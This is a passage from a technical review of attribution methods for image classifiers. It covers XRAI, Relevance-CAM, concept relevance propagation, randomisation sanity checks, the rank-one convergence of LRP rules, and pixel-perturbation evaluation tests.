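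The ranking depends on the tag having a segment of its own. If its print is so thin and faint that the software merges it with the meadow, the merged segment has a relevance of 4 spread over 20,500 pixels, or about 0.2 per 1,000. The horse then ranks first and the meadow second, and a viewer would conclude that the network uses grass.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested XRAI by blurring a picture completely and then sharpening the regions that a method ranked highest. They plotted the recovery of the class probability against the amount of information in the picture, which they estimated from the size of the compressed file. The score is the area under this curve:

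| Method | ResNet-50 | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.601 |
| Random pixels | 0.445 | 0.278 |
| Gradient × input | 0.315 | 0.298 |

XRAI's grouping of pixels into regions greatly improved on integrated gradients, but XRAI did no better than Grad-CAM overall. Part of the improvement may come from the shape of the regions, because a blurred picture with a sharp patch is more like a classifier's training images than one with scattered sharp dots. Distinguishing this effect from a better choice of pixels would require comparing the methods at equal coarseness.

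XRAI had a much clearer lead over Grad-CAM in matching the outlines of objects, with an area under the curve of 0.836 against 0.742. But XRAI's segments follow colour edges in the photograph, which are often the outlines of objects, so some of this lead comes from the segmentation rather than the network.

*SWAG*, a method from 2021, can compute the superpixels from the saliency map instead of the photograph's colours. The borders then separate areas of high and low importance, which might keep a faint tag apart from the meadow. However, noise in the map then affects the shapes of the regions as well as their scores.

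### Relevance-CAM

Regions can also come from a third source, feature maps. The class activation map (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, was for networks that average each final feature map and feed the averages into a single output layer. The class score is then a weighted sum of the feature maps, so, as *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) explains, the values in the CAM add up to the score. Grad-CAM extends CAM to other networks but generally loses this property, partly because it drops negative values.

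In 2021, Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Relevance-CAM*, replaced Grad-CAM's weights with relevance:

$$L^c = \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \qquad\text{with}\qquad \alpha_k^c = \sum_{x,y} R_k^c(x,y)$$

Here $A^k$ is the *k*-th feature map of some layer and $R_k^c(x,y)$ is the relevance of its neuron at position (*x*, *y*). In Grad-CAM, $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient over the feature map. Lee and colleagues object that a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature map, not how much the map contributed. The objection holds for the weight, but Grad-CAM also multiplies the weight by the activations, so an inactive feature map adds nothing under either method.

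More importantly, gradients become noisy in layers closer to the input. Lee and colleagues instead pass relevance back with the z⁺-rule, which produces less noise. Because this rule hardly distinguishes between classes, they start with the logit $S_c$ at the chosen class and $-S_c/(N-1)$ at each of the other *N* − 1 classes. For a logit of 10 and 1,000 classes, each of the other classes starts at about −0.01.

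The values of a Relevance-CAM map are not shares of the output. The starting values add up to zero, so the rules conserve a total relevance of zero instead of the logit. Even if propagation started from the logit, multiplying by the activations would change the total. For example, if two feature maps each have a relevance of 2 and their activations add up to 10 and 1, they contributed equally to the score, but their totals in the finished map are 20 and 2.

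Lee and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks had classified correctly. To compute the average drop, they kept the half of the pixels with the highest values, masked the rest and recorded the percentage by which the class probability fell, so lower is better. Overlap is the area shared by the map's region and the object's box, divided by the total area they cover together. The comparison included Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by the network's score for the class when that map is used to mask the image.

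| Test | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop, ResNet-50, second stage | 74.9% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Average drop, ResNet-50, last stage | 23.1% | 21.9% | 21.5% |
| Average drop, VGG-16, third pooling layer | 85.4% | 76.1% | 72.3% |
| Average drop, VGG-16, last pooling layer | 23.2% | 21.2% | 22.4% |
| Overlap, ResNet-50, first stage | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Overlap, ResNet-50, last stage | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

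The choice of weights makes almost no difference at the last stage, where most people use Grad-CAM. Relevance-CAM is clearly better in the middle of ResNet-50, where its maps also have finer detail, but only modestly better in the middle of VGG-16.

The overlap score can also penalize a faithful map. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that such a map can reveal a shortcut that people do not want the model to use. A map that correctly marked the photographer's tag would therefore score lower.

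Lee and colleagues also conclude that even the first stage of ResNet-50 extracts class-specific information, because their maps from that stage separate a zebra from an elephant. They argue that relevance only weights the feature maps, so some feature map must already separate the two animals. But a feature map that responds to stripes would separate them without being specific to zebras.

### Concept relevance propagation

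Regions show where the evidence lies but not what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by propagating relevance through only some of a layer's channels. A channel is a feature map together with the filter that produces it, and the paper treats each channel as one concept, such as "fur" or "eye".

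Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs LRP as usual from the class score down to a chosen layer. There it sets the relevance of every neuron outside the chosen channels to zero, and then continues to the pixels:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j R_j$$

The mask $m_j$ is 1 if neuron *j* belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. It changes the backward pass but not the network, and the activations and denominators stay the same.

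In the two-pixel network from the worked example, the map conditional on hidden neuron 1 assigns the two pixels relevances of 1 and 2, and the map conditional on hidden neuron 2 assigns them −2 and 1. The two maps add up to the full map of −1 and 3.

The conditional maps of all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. If the rules conserve relevance, the sum of each map is that channel's share of the logit, and the sum over one region of the map is the part of that share that comes from the region. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) treats all of these sums as the same quantity, computed for a set of pixels, a set of channels or both.

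Channels have no labels, so Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which a channel was most relevant to a class and have people judge what those images have in common. They choose images by relevance rather than activation because a channel can be active without helping the prediction. For example, several channels in a VGG-16 responded to the buttons of both remote controls and laptops. Channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control" and negative relevance for "laptop", while the reverse was true of a channel for keyboard layouts.

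Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated the whole procedure on a picture of a safe, where the LRP map of a VGG-16 marked a horizontal band containing a watermark. They ranked the channels by relevance within that band, and the reference pictures for the top channels showed white strokes in written characters. They then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another. The network's confidence changed, but it could still recognise the safe, so they concluded that the watermark helped but was not decisive.

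That conclusion assumes that the 20 channels carried most of the information about the watermark. Erasing the watermark from the picture would be a more direct check. One of the channels also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, where it was useful, so deleting it permanently could harm other classes.

Of these methods, CRP has the best evidence that it helps people. Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the picture and another to ignore it. Groups of 25 people then judged from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, they recognised its influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. The figures were 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients they were 54% and 50%, which is no better than guessing.

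Even so, participants rated the CRP explanations the least clear, and those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident. The participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study does not show that CRP would have helped them discover the border.

### Segmentation, floods and written explanations

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) extended CRP to networks that outline objects or draw boxes around them. Ordinary relevance maps for these networks often just repeat the object's outline. For segmentation, the backward pass starts from every output pixel that the network assigned to the class, so relevance is a share of the sum of those pixels' logits.

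One network outlined a horse partly by using a channel for vertical bars, and that channel's conditional map marked a hurdle. A frisbee detector relied on channels for dogs. Setting those channels to zero lowered the frisbee's logit by about 6%, while painting the dog out of the picture made the detector miss the frisbee. Other channels may also have carried information about the dog, which could explain the difference. The measured reliance therefore depends heavily on whether one removes the channels or the dog itself.

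Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, applied these techniques to drone pictures of floods. They grouped a detector's training examples by which channels had relevance, which produced separate groups for white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry vehicles. They could then compare a new detection with the nearest group. In one case, this comparison flagged a roof window that the detector had mistaken for a white car, because a channel for the side windows of white vehicles had unusually high relevance. This is a promising way to catch errors, but a single example does not show how often it works.

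Heydari and colleagues' flood network also contains gates, which multiply one signal by a number between 0 and 1 computed from another. They assign all the relevance to the multiplied signal and none to the gate. This conserves relevance, but the map cannot show which parts of the picture opened the gate.

Both studies tested their channel rankings by deleting channels in order of relevance. The ε-rule usually did better than the z⁺-rule, although the z⁺-rule gives cleaner pixel-level maps. Gradients and Grad-CAM were often about as good as the ε-rule, so finding the important channels does not necessarily require LRP.

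*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to turn CRP results into text for people without technical training. GPT-4o names the pattern in each channel's reference pictures, relates it to the photograph and writes a summary. For a picture of an American chameleon, the summary attributed 40.62% to lizards, 21.35% to elongated shapes, 21.29% to green leaves or stems and the rest to two other concepts.

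The five percentages add up to exactly 100, so they appear to be shares of the five selected channels' total relevance, not of the logit. A reader cannot tell how much the other channels contributed.

The text can also make a weak explanation sound convincing. One channel, which the model had labelled "wooden cylindrical objects", responded to the French fries in a picture of a cheeseburger. The model's explanation was that fries often come with cheeseburgers. That may be why the channel mattered, but the model had been instructed to look for such associations, and nobody tested the explanation by covering the fries.

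In a questionnaire with eight pictures, 21 volunteers agreed in 75% of their answers that the summary helped them understand the prediction, but in only 61% that the descriptions matched the highlighted areas. The study with the black border tested whether people could tell what the network relied on, whereas this questionnaire only collected opinions.

### The horse and the tag

To compare all four methods on the imagined photograph, suppose the meadow contains a wire fence. A channel that detects thin strokes responds to both the fence and the tag, but the later layers use it only in the corner where the tag is. This is possible in VGG-16 because its fully connected layers have separate weights for each position. The channel has a relevance of 2.5, all on the tag. The tag's remaining 0.5 of relevance comes through other channels.

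If the channel's activations add up to 4 on the tag and 8 on the fence, Relevance-CAM with an ordinary start multiplies both by 2.5 and gives the tag 10 and the fence 20. The fence scores higher than the tag, although it contributed nothing through this channel. CRP gives the tag 2.5 and the fence 0.

| Method | What it would show | What it would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the horse | Half of the logit comes from outside the horse | That most of this half comes from the tag |
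| XRAI | The tag ranks first and the horse second | How much each contributed, and the tag itself if it merges with the meadow |
| Relevance-CAM | Coarse patches on the horse, the tag and the fence | That the network did not use the strokes on the fence |
| CRP | A quarter of the logit comes from the tag through a channel for thin strokes | The evidence in channels that nobody inspected |

The methods work better in combination. XRAI can highlight the tag even if no one suspected it beforehand. Summing the relevance inside a box around the tag then gives its full share, 3 out of 10, and CRP suggests that the network responds to the print and not to the colour of the corner. None of these methods measures whether the score would fall by 3 without the tag.

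## Whether the map depends on the trained weights and the class

The sum of the relevance in a region is informative only if the map depends on the network's decision. For a given photograph, the class score depends on the trained weights and the chosen class, so a map that explains the score must change when either changes. A map that stays the same may still show something true about the photograph, but it cannot explain why the network gave "cat" a high score.

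### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this requirement into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The weight test compares a trained network's map with the map from the same network after some of its weights are replaced with random numbers. In the cascading version, they randomised the layers cumulatively, from the one nearest the output down to the one nearest the pixels. For the label test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network is no more accurate than random guessing on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

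The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass, produced almost the same map however many layers had random weights. A later study found that a bug in the code had exaggerated this result for the early layers, but confirmed that the map does not depend on the weights of the last layers.

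Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient × input, which equals LRP's basic rule, but did not run LRP itself. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. They also computed the rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels. The correlation reflected the visible similarity when computed on absolute values, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

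The difference comes from the pixel values. On a handwritten digit whose background is exactly zero, gradient × input is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the gradient is. A viewer therefore sees a digit even if the weights are random. The signs change with the weights, but a viewer who looks only at the shape will miss this. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

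Untrained convolutions can also produce maps that show edges. Suppose a network applies one random 3 × 3 filter, then a ReLU, and adds up the results. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons that cover it are active. In a uniform area, the same pattern of neurons is active around every pixel, so the derivative is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

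### Why the later layers lose their influence

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested LRP on 200 ImageNet pictures with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They used SSIM to measure the similarity between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class. It was very close to 1 for the z⁺-rule and several related methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Randomising the weights from the top layer down split the methods into the same two groups. For one photograph, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled from 0 to 1, differed by an L1 norm of only 0.000371.

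The cause is a property of matrix products. For a fixed photograph, passing relevance down through one layer with the z⁺-rule amounts to multiplying it by a matrix without negative entries. Each column of the matrix describes how one upper neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below. Going through several layers multiplies their matrices together. As an example, suppose every layer has the matrix

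$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing *A* by 3 would make each column add up to 1, as conservation requires, but would not change the columns' directions. The cosine in the table measures how closely the two columns of *A* align, with 1 meaning they point in the same direction. The table's last two columns show how much of its relevance each upper neuron sends to pixel 1.

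| Layers | Columns of the product | Cosine | From upper neuron 1 | From upper neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.80 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 0.976 | 56% | 44% |
| 3 | (14, 13) and (13, 14) | 0.997 | 52% | 48% |

After ten layers, the two percentages would be 50.001% and 49.999%, so it would hardly matter which upper neuron the relevance came from. In the limit, the product has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single column. Any relevance that enters at the top then comes out as the same pattern, multiplied by some number. Choosing another class or randomising the last layer changes only this number. Scaling the map for display removes the number's size, so at most the map's sign changes.

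Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Each column of the product is a positive mixture of the first matrix's columns, so it lies inside the cone they form, and the cone narrows with each further layer.

A real network has a limited number of layers, so the theorem cannot establish how far convergence gets. Sixt and colleagues measured this by replacing the relevance at an upper layer with two unrelated random vectors and passing both down. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine between the two results reached at least 0.99. In a small six-layer network, the median cosine for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999.

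The theorem also covers the z^B-rule and the squared-weight rule from deep Taylor decomposition, since neither has negative entries. It does not cover the basic rule, which does have negative entries. For example, the columns of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) stay at right angles in every power of the matrix. The basic rule did not converge in the measurements, and the ε-rule with a small ε should behave almost the same.

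The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also has negative entries, but it still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Larger values prevent convergence but make the maps noisy. Sixt and colleagues did not measure the γ-rule. It approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows, so it should converge when γ is large but not when γ is near zero.

DeepLIFT provides good evidence that negative values matter. It keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each influence the other, and it converged only when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction.

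Convolutional layers slow the convergence across the whole picture, because the columns for distant positions do not overlap. Sixt and Landgraf noted that composites on VGG-16 can therefore still respond to the class by making whole areas stronger or weaker. Composites did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. Its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix the whole picture.

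A map that is insensitive to the later layers may still be useful for some tasks. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features may be enough to predict the disease and the image contains no competing evidence. A photograph of a cat and a dog is much harder because it contains evidence for both classes.

### How much a map should change

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defended LRP, which several of them had helped to develop. They accept that a map should depend on the weights. But they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change, because LRP and guided backpropagation beat gradient methods when the researchers covered relevant areas and measured the effect on the prediction.

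Part of their explanation is that noise lowers SSIM, as it did for the LRP maps in the test of the SR map. A method that ignored the network and drew a new random map every time would have an SSIM near zero, an almost perfect result on the randomisation test. Gradient maps of deep networks also resemble noise, and we can't tell from a low similarity whether a map depends on the weights or is just erratic.

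Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Binder and colleagues randomised a VGG-16 above its twelfth layer. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth patch of lake, no layer above them can, whether trained or random. In the LRP maps, the lake and the grass remained irrelevant and the outlines of a fish and a golf ball remained visible, a pattern that a faithful map should keep.

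They also proved that large activations tend to dominate even when the weights above them are random. If there are equal numbers of large and small activations and the large ones are ten times larger, their formula gives a probability of about 3% that the small ones contribute more. In a ResNet-34, the skip connection carried much of the signal past a randomised layer. The 1,000 logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated, so a nearly unchanged map was correct.

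These are good reasons not to expect a completely new map after top-down randomisation. They do not explain why the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" are nearly identical, because both maps used the same weights. The VGG-16 maps in the defence also came from a composite, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the γ-rule in the convolutional ones, so they provide little evidence about the z⁺-rule when it is used in every layer.

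The apparent effect of randomising weights also depends on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, an LRP variant based on writing the network as a difference of two convex functions. Randomising the last three feed-forward layers of a VGG-16 left the rank correlation at about 1.00, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. Judged by rank correlation alone, the map seems not to depend on those layers, but the drop in SSIM suggests that it changed substantially.

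### Revised versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two revisions to the randomisation test. The smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the picture before the comparison, and randomises the network starting with the layers nearest the pixels. Gradient maps then looked much less sensitive to the weights, while z⁺ maps hardly changed. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore favoured the gradient methods, as Binder and colleagues argued, but removing it narrowed the gap only slightly.

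The efficient version compares maps only before and after randomising the entire network. It measures the relative rise in complexity:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. The idea is that a random network should produce a less orderly map, but a histogram does not record where the values are. If all the relevance moved from a dog to a cat and the values stayed the same, the score would be zero, the same as for an unchanged map.

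The rankings differed greatly between this version and the original. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient methods. In some settings, the ε-rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random values.

Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map at all. This test is very lenient because even a tiny change in the map counts, and every method that Hedström and colleagues examined passes it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task.

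### Alignment with the picture

The rank-one theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, although its maps behave much like those of the z⁺-rule. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for how both methods behave. They discard negative terms during the backward pass, and what remains tends to point in the direction of the input.

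A neuron without a bias is active only if its weight vector is within 90° of the input. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and three active neurons have weight vectors of length 1 at −45°, 0° and 45° to it. If the output multiplies them by −1, −1 and +1, the gradient is about (−1, 1.41), which points away from the input. Discarding the two negative terms leaves (0.71, 0.71), which is 45° from the input. With many neurons whose weights point in random directions, the remaining vectors average out to the direction of the input.

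Zheng and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer with random weights, and show under further conditions that alignment in an upper layer improves alignment below. Randomising the top layers therefore leaves the picture visible in the map. The maps from a VGG-16 with random weights resembled the photograph, while those from a VGG-16 with trained weights lost background details such as leaves and branches but kept the edges of the bird.

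Two experiments test this account against the earlier ones. In one, Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them, keeping just 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content. They count this as evidence against the rank-one account, which predicts that no change to the upper layers should affect the maps. But the evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the upper layers of a convolutional network can still determine which areas receive relevance, and removing nearly all their connections could leave large areas without any.

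The other experiment is more convincing. It compared backward passes started from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations with passes started from only the smallest nonzero 10%. When the passes started in the upper layers, the two maps aligned with the picture equally well, so large activations alone cannot explain why the maps keep their structure.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which information from the picture the network uses, not how much each pixel contributes to the score. This reading fits the difference between trained and random networks, but it means the maps miss much of what relevance was supposed to measure. A map can add up to the logit and resemble the picture without dividing the logit correctly among the pixels.

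### Different routes, similar maps

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes that lead to the pixels as well as the finished maps. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players choose paths through the network, one for positive and one for negative influence. Each path has a probability, and the map combines the weighted paths that end at each pixel. For two networks *A* and *B*, the distance between their path probabilities is

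$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

where $\zeta$ is a path and $\Pi$ its probability. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no path in common.

Under cascading randomisation, the path distance for both the gradient and the αβ-rule rose sharply at the first random layer, then stayed near the level for two entirely random networks. But with a fully randomised VGG-16, the ε-rule's map kept some of its structure, with a rank correlation of 0.341 with the original map, ignoring signs. The study did not measure path distance for the ε-rule, so the two findings concern different methods. The path distance had almost no correlation with the similarity of gradient or αβ maps from picture to picture.

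*Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that changing the backward calculation does not make the map a better explanation. Combining the paths into one number per pixel discards information.

The distance can also be large when the function and the map are unchanged. Suppose a network computes its score through hidden neuron 1 and ignores neuron 2. Swapping the two neurons, along with all their weights, changes neither the function nor the map. But every relevance path now goes through neuron 2, so the original and swapped networks have no paths in common and the distance is 1. A large distance therefore shows that relevance took different paths, which may or may not reflect a different decision.

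### Subtracting the other classes

If the maps for two classes are nearly the same, subtracting one from the other should bring out the difference. Contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018, does this with the z⁺-rule:

$$R = \max\big(0,\ n(R^{(k)}) - n(R^{(\neg k)})\big)$$

The map $R^{(k)}$ starts from the logit of the chosen class, and $R^{(\neg k)}$ starts from the logits of all the other classes. The function *n* divides a map by its sum.

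In the example with the matrix *A*, suppose each upper neuron stands for one class. After three layers, the maps are (0.519, 0.481) and (0.481, 0.519). Contrastive LRP gives the first class a map of (0.037, 0), which correctly marks the pixel that favours it. After ten layers, the difference between the two maps would be only 0.000017 at that pixel, but scaling for display would make the pixel just as bright. The brightness therefore does not show the amount of evidence, and with enough layers the difference is no larger than a rounding error.

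Sixt and colleagues report that contrastive maps resemble the difference between their cat and spaniel maps, and that the subtraction does not solve the convergence problem. The subtraction can still help locate an object on VGG-16, where the class affects how much relevance each area receives. However, the formula sets negative differences to zero, which hides areas that favour the other classes.

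Softmax-gradient LRP builds the contrast into the starting values. It gives the output neuron of each class *c* the derivative of the chosen class's probability $P_k$ with respect to that class's logit:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} P_k(1 - P_k) & \text{if } c = k \\ -P_k P_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the chosen class has a probability of 0.6 and two others have 0.3 and 0.1, the starting values are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. The more probable of the other two classes gets the larger negative value, which suits the question of why the network chose one class over another. As in Relevance-CAM, the starting values add up to zero, so the map does not show shares of the logit. For a very confident prediction, all the starting values are close to zero and the map is faint before scaling.

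Changing the starting values does not change the matrices further down. If the z⁺-rule turns every class into almost the same pattern, the positive and negative starting values nearly cancel, and the map is again a small remainder. Subtraction makes more sense with the basic rule, because the difference between two maps in their original units is gradient × input for the difference between the two logits, a well-defined quantity. The resulting map is still as noisy as any other from that rule.

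### Two networks, one function

A map can also differ between two networks that give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues call for implementation invariance, which means that such networks should receive the same maps. Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently can violate this requirement.

An earlier example was a network that computes $(x_1 + x_2) - x_2$ with two hidden neurons. For inputs that are never negative, a simpler network with one hidden neuron that copies $x_1$ computes the same function. With both inputs at 1, the relevances of the two inputs are as follows:

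| Rule | Simple network | Network with two hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| γ = 0.25 | 1 and 0 | 0.83 and 0.17 |
| z⁺ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The second input cannot affect the score in either network. The γ-rule and the z⁺-rule still give it positive relevance in the larger network, because they give too little weight to the neuron that cancels it. The basic rule gives it no relevance, because that rule is equivalent to gradient × input, which depends only on the function the network computes.

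Calling the second input positive evidence is wrong whether LRP is meant to describe the network's function or its calculation. The input does pass through the larger network, but its effects cancel, and a map of the calculation would have to show that. Two separately trained networks will rarely compute exactly the same function, so the problem arises mainly when someone rewrites a network, for instance by merging batch normalisation into a convolution.

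Kindermans and colleagues devised a related test that adds a constant to every input and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate. All activations and scores stay the same, so any change in the map is unwanted, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods. Some methods still gave different explanations, according to the summary of the result in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025).

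Gradient × input fails this test. If the score is $x_1 + x_2$ and the pixel values are 1 and 2, the relevances are also 1 and 2. Adding 10 to both pixels and setting the bias to −20 leaves the score at 3, but the relevances become 11 and 12, with −20 for the bias. The plain gradient stays the same. This matters in practice because subtracting the average colour from a photograph is a shift of this kind.

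The flat rule passes the shift test, and so does the z^B-rule if its lowest and highest pixel values shift by the same amount as the input. A composite with either rule in the first layer therefore also passes, but it can still violate implementation invariance. The basic rule satisfies implementation invariance but fails the shift test.

### Regions built from insensitive maps

A region computed from a relevance map cannot change unless the map changes. If the z⁺-rule gives nearly the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", the salient relevance map will normally mark the same attention areas for both. Summing the relevance inside a box around each animal will not distinguish the classes either, because each box will hold nearly the same share of the relevance for both classes.

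Building regions can remove sensitivity that the original map had. Randomising the weights mainly changed the signs in a gradient × input map. An SR map made from absolute values discards those signs, so it may mark the same bird for a trained network and a partly random one. XRAI takes its segments from the photograph, so even a random map produces regions with the outlines of real objects, and only their ranking can depend on the network. Anyone who presents an attention area should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including the step that forms the regions, with random weights and with a different class.

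## Tests against the network's behaviour and against known answers

A map that responds to the weights and the class may still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers check for this either by removing the parts of the picture that the map ranks highest and recording how the network's score changes, or by building a case in which they already know which pixels can matter.

### Pixel flipping and region perturbation

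Bach and colleagues introduced pixel flipping for images with only two pixel values. They switched the most relevant pixels to the opposite value, one after another, and recorded how fast the class score fell. A pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite value, so Samek and colleagues generalised the test to region perturbation:

1. Divide the photograph into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank the squares by relevance.
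2. Replace all the pixels in the top square with random values and record the class score.
3. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier replacements in place, and continue for 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture.
4. Repeat everything ten times with new random values.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the score:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big) \Big\rangle$$

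Here $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after *k* replacements, *L* is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote the average over all pictures. Suppose a score starts at 10. Replacing three squares in one map's order lowers it to 6, 5 and 5, and another map's order lowers it to 9, 7 and 5. The AOPC is 3.5 for the first map and 2.25 for the second. The first is higher, although both orders end at the same score, because the first map's order replaces the important square sooner.

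Samek and colleagues tested the methods on 5,040 pictures each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three, with the ε-rule slightly ahead of the αβ-rule. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus used to trace activations back to pixels, came second. Gradient maps did worst, and on SUN397 they fell below a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest this is because the scene classifier was trained on MIT Places, so its derivatives mean little on the rather different pictures of SUN397. All the methods scored lower relative to random order on scenes than on ImageNet, because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere.

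The result supports only a narrow claim that LRP beats gradients. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while random colours are a large change, so the test favours methods that address large changes. The gradient maps also showed only the size of the derivative. The study did not compare LRP with gradient × input, although the ε-rule nearly reproduces it at ε = 0.01, one of the two settings in the study.

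AOPC depends on the network as well as the map. On CIFAR-10, it rose with the network's accuracy during training. Scores are therefore comparable only between maps of the same network on the same pictures.

A large drop in accuracy after masking relevant pixels does not show that a relevance map is specific to the network that produced it. Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, trained 20 VGG-16 networks to recognise either the identity or the gender of people in photographs. They then masked the most relevant pixels of each face, using either the network's own LRP maps or those of a network with different random starting weights in its last layer. Accuracy fell by about the same amount with either set of maps.

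The two networks had the same convolutional layers, which partly explains this result. Masks from networks pretrained on different data (ImageNet instead of faces, or the reverse) did less damage in three of the four groups. The test can therefore distinguish between networks, but only if they differ enough.

### Unfamiliar pictures

The main objection to removal tests is that they produce pictures unlike any in the training data. A square of random colours has sharp edges and an odd texture, so the score may fall because of the square itself rather than the loss of what it covers.

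Researchers have tried gentler replacements, such as a blur or the picture's average colour. These add fewer false edges, but the shape and position of a patch can still carry information, as Rao and colleagues also note. If a map picks out a bird exactly, the grey patch that replaces it has the shape of a bird. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, estimate the missing values from the surrounding pixels and add a little noise, which makes the outline harder to detect. This works best for small gaps, because the pixels around a large object such as a horse do not determine what is behind it.

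Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, retrained the network on pictures from which they had removed the top-ranked pixels. The retrained network is familiar with the gaps, but it is not the network that the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a photographer's tag. A correct map marks the tag, so the new training pictures lack it, and the retrained network learns to recognise the horse instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct map scores poorly.

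The pattern of the removed pixels matters too. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) tested Grad-CAM and the related Grad-CAM++ on a small convolutional network trained to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. In 200 pictures, the pixels each map ranked highest were replaced with a blurred version. The score was the area under the curve of the class probability, so lower was better. Grad-CAM scored 0.356 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.340, both worse than the 0.225 from deleting pixels at random.

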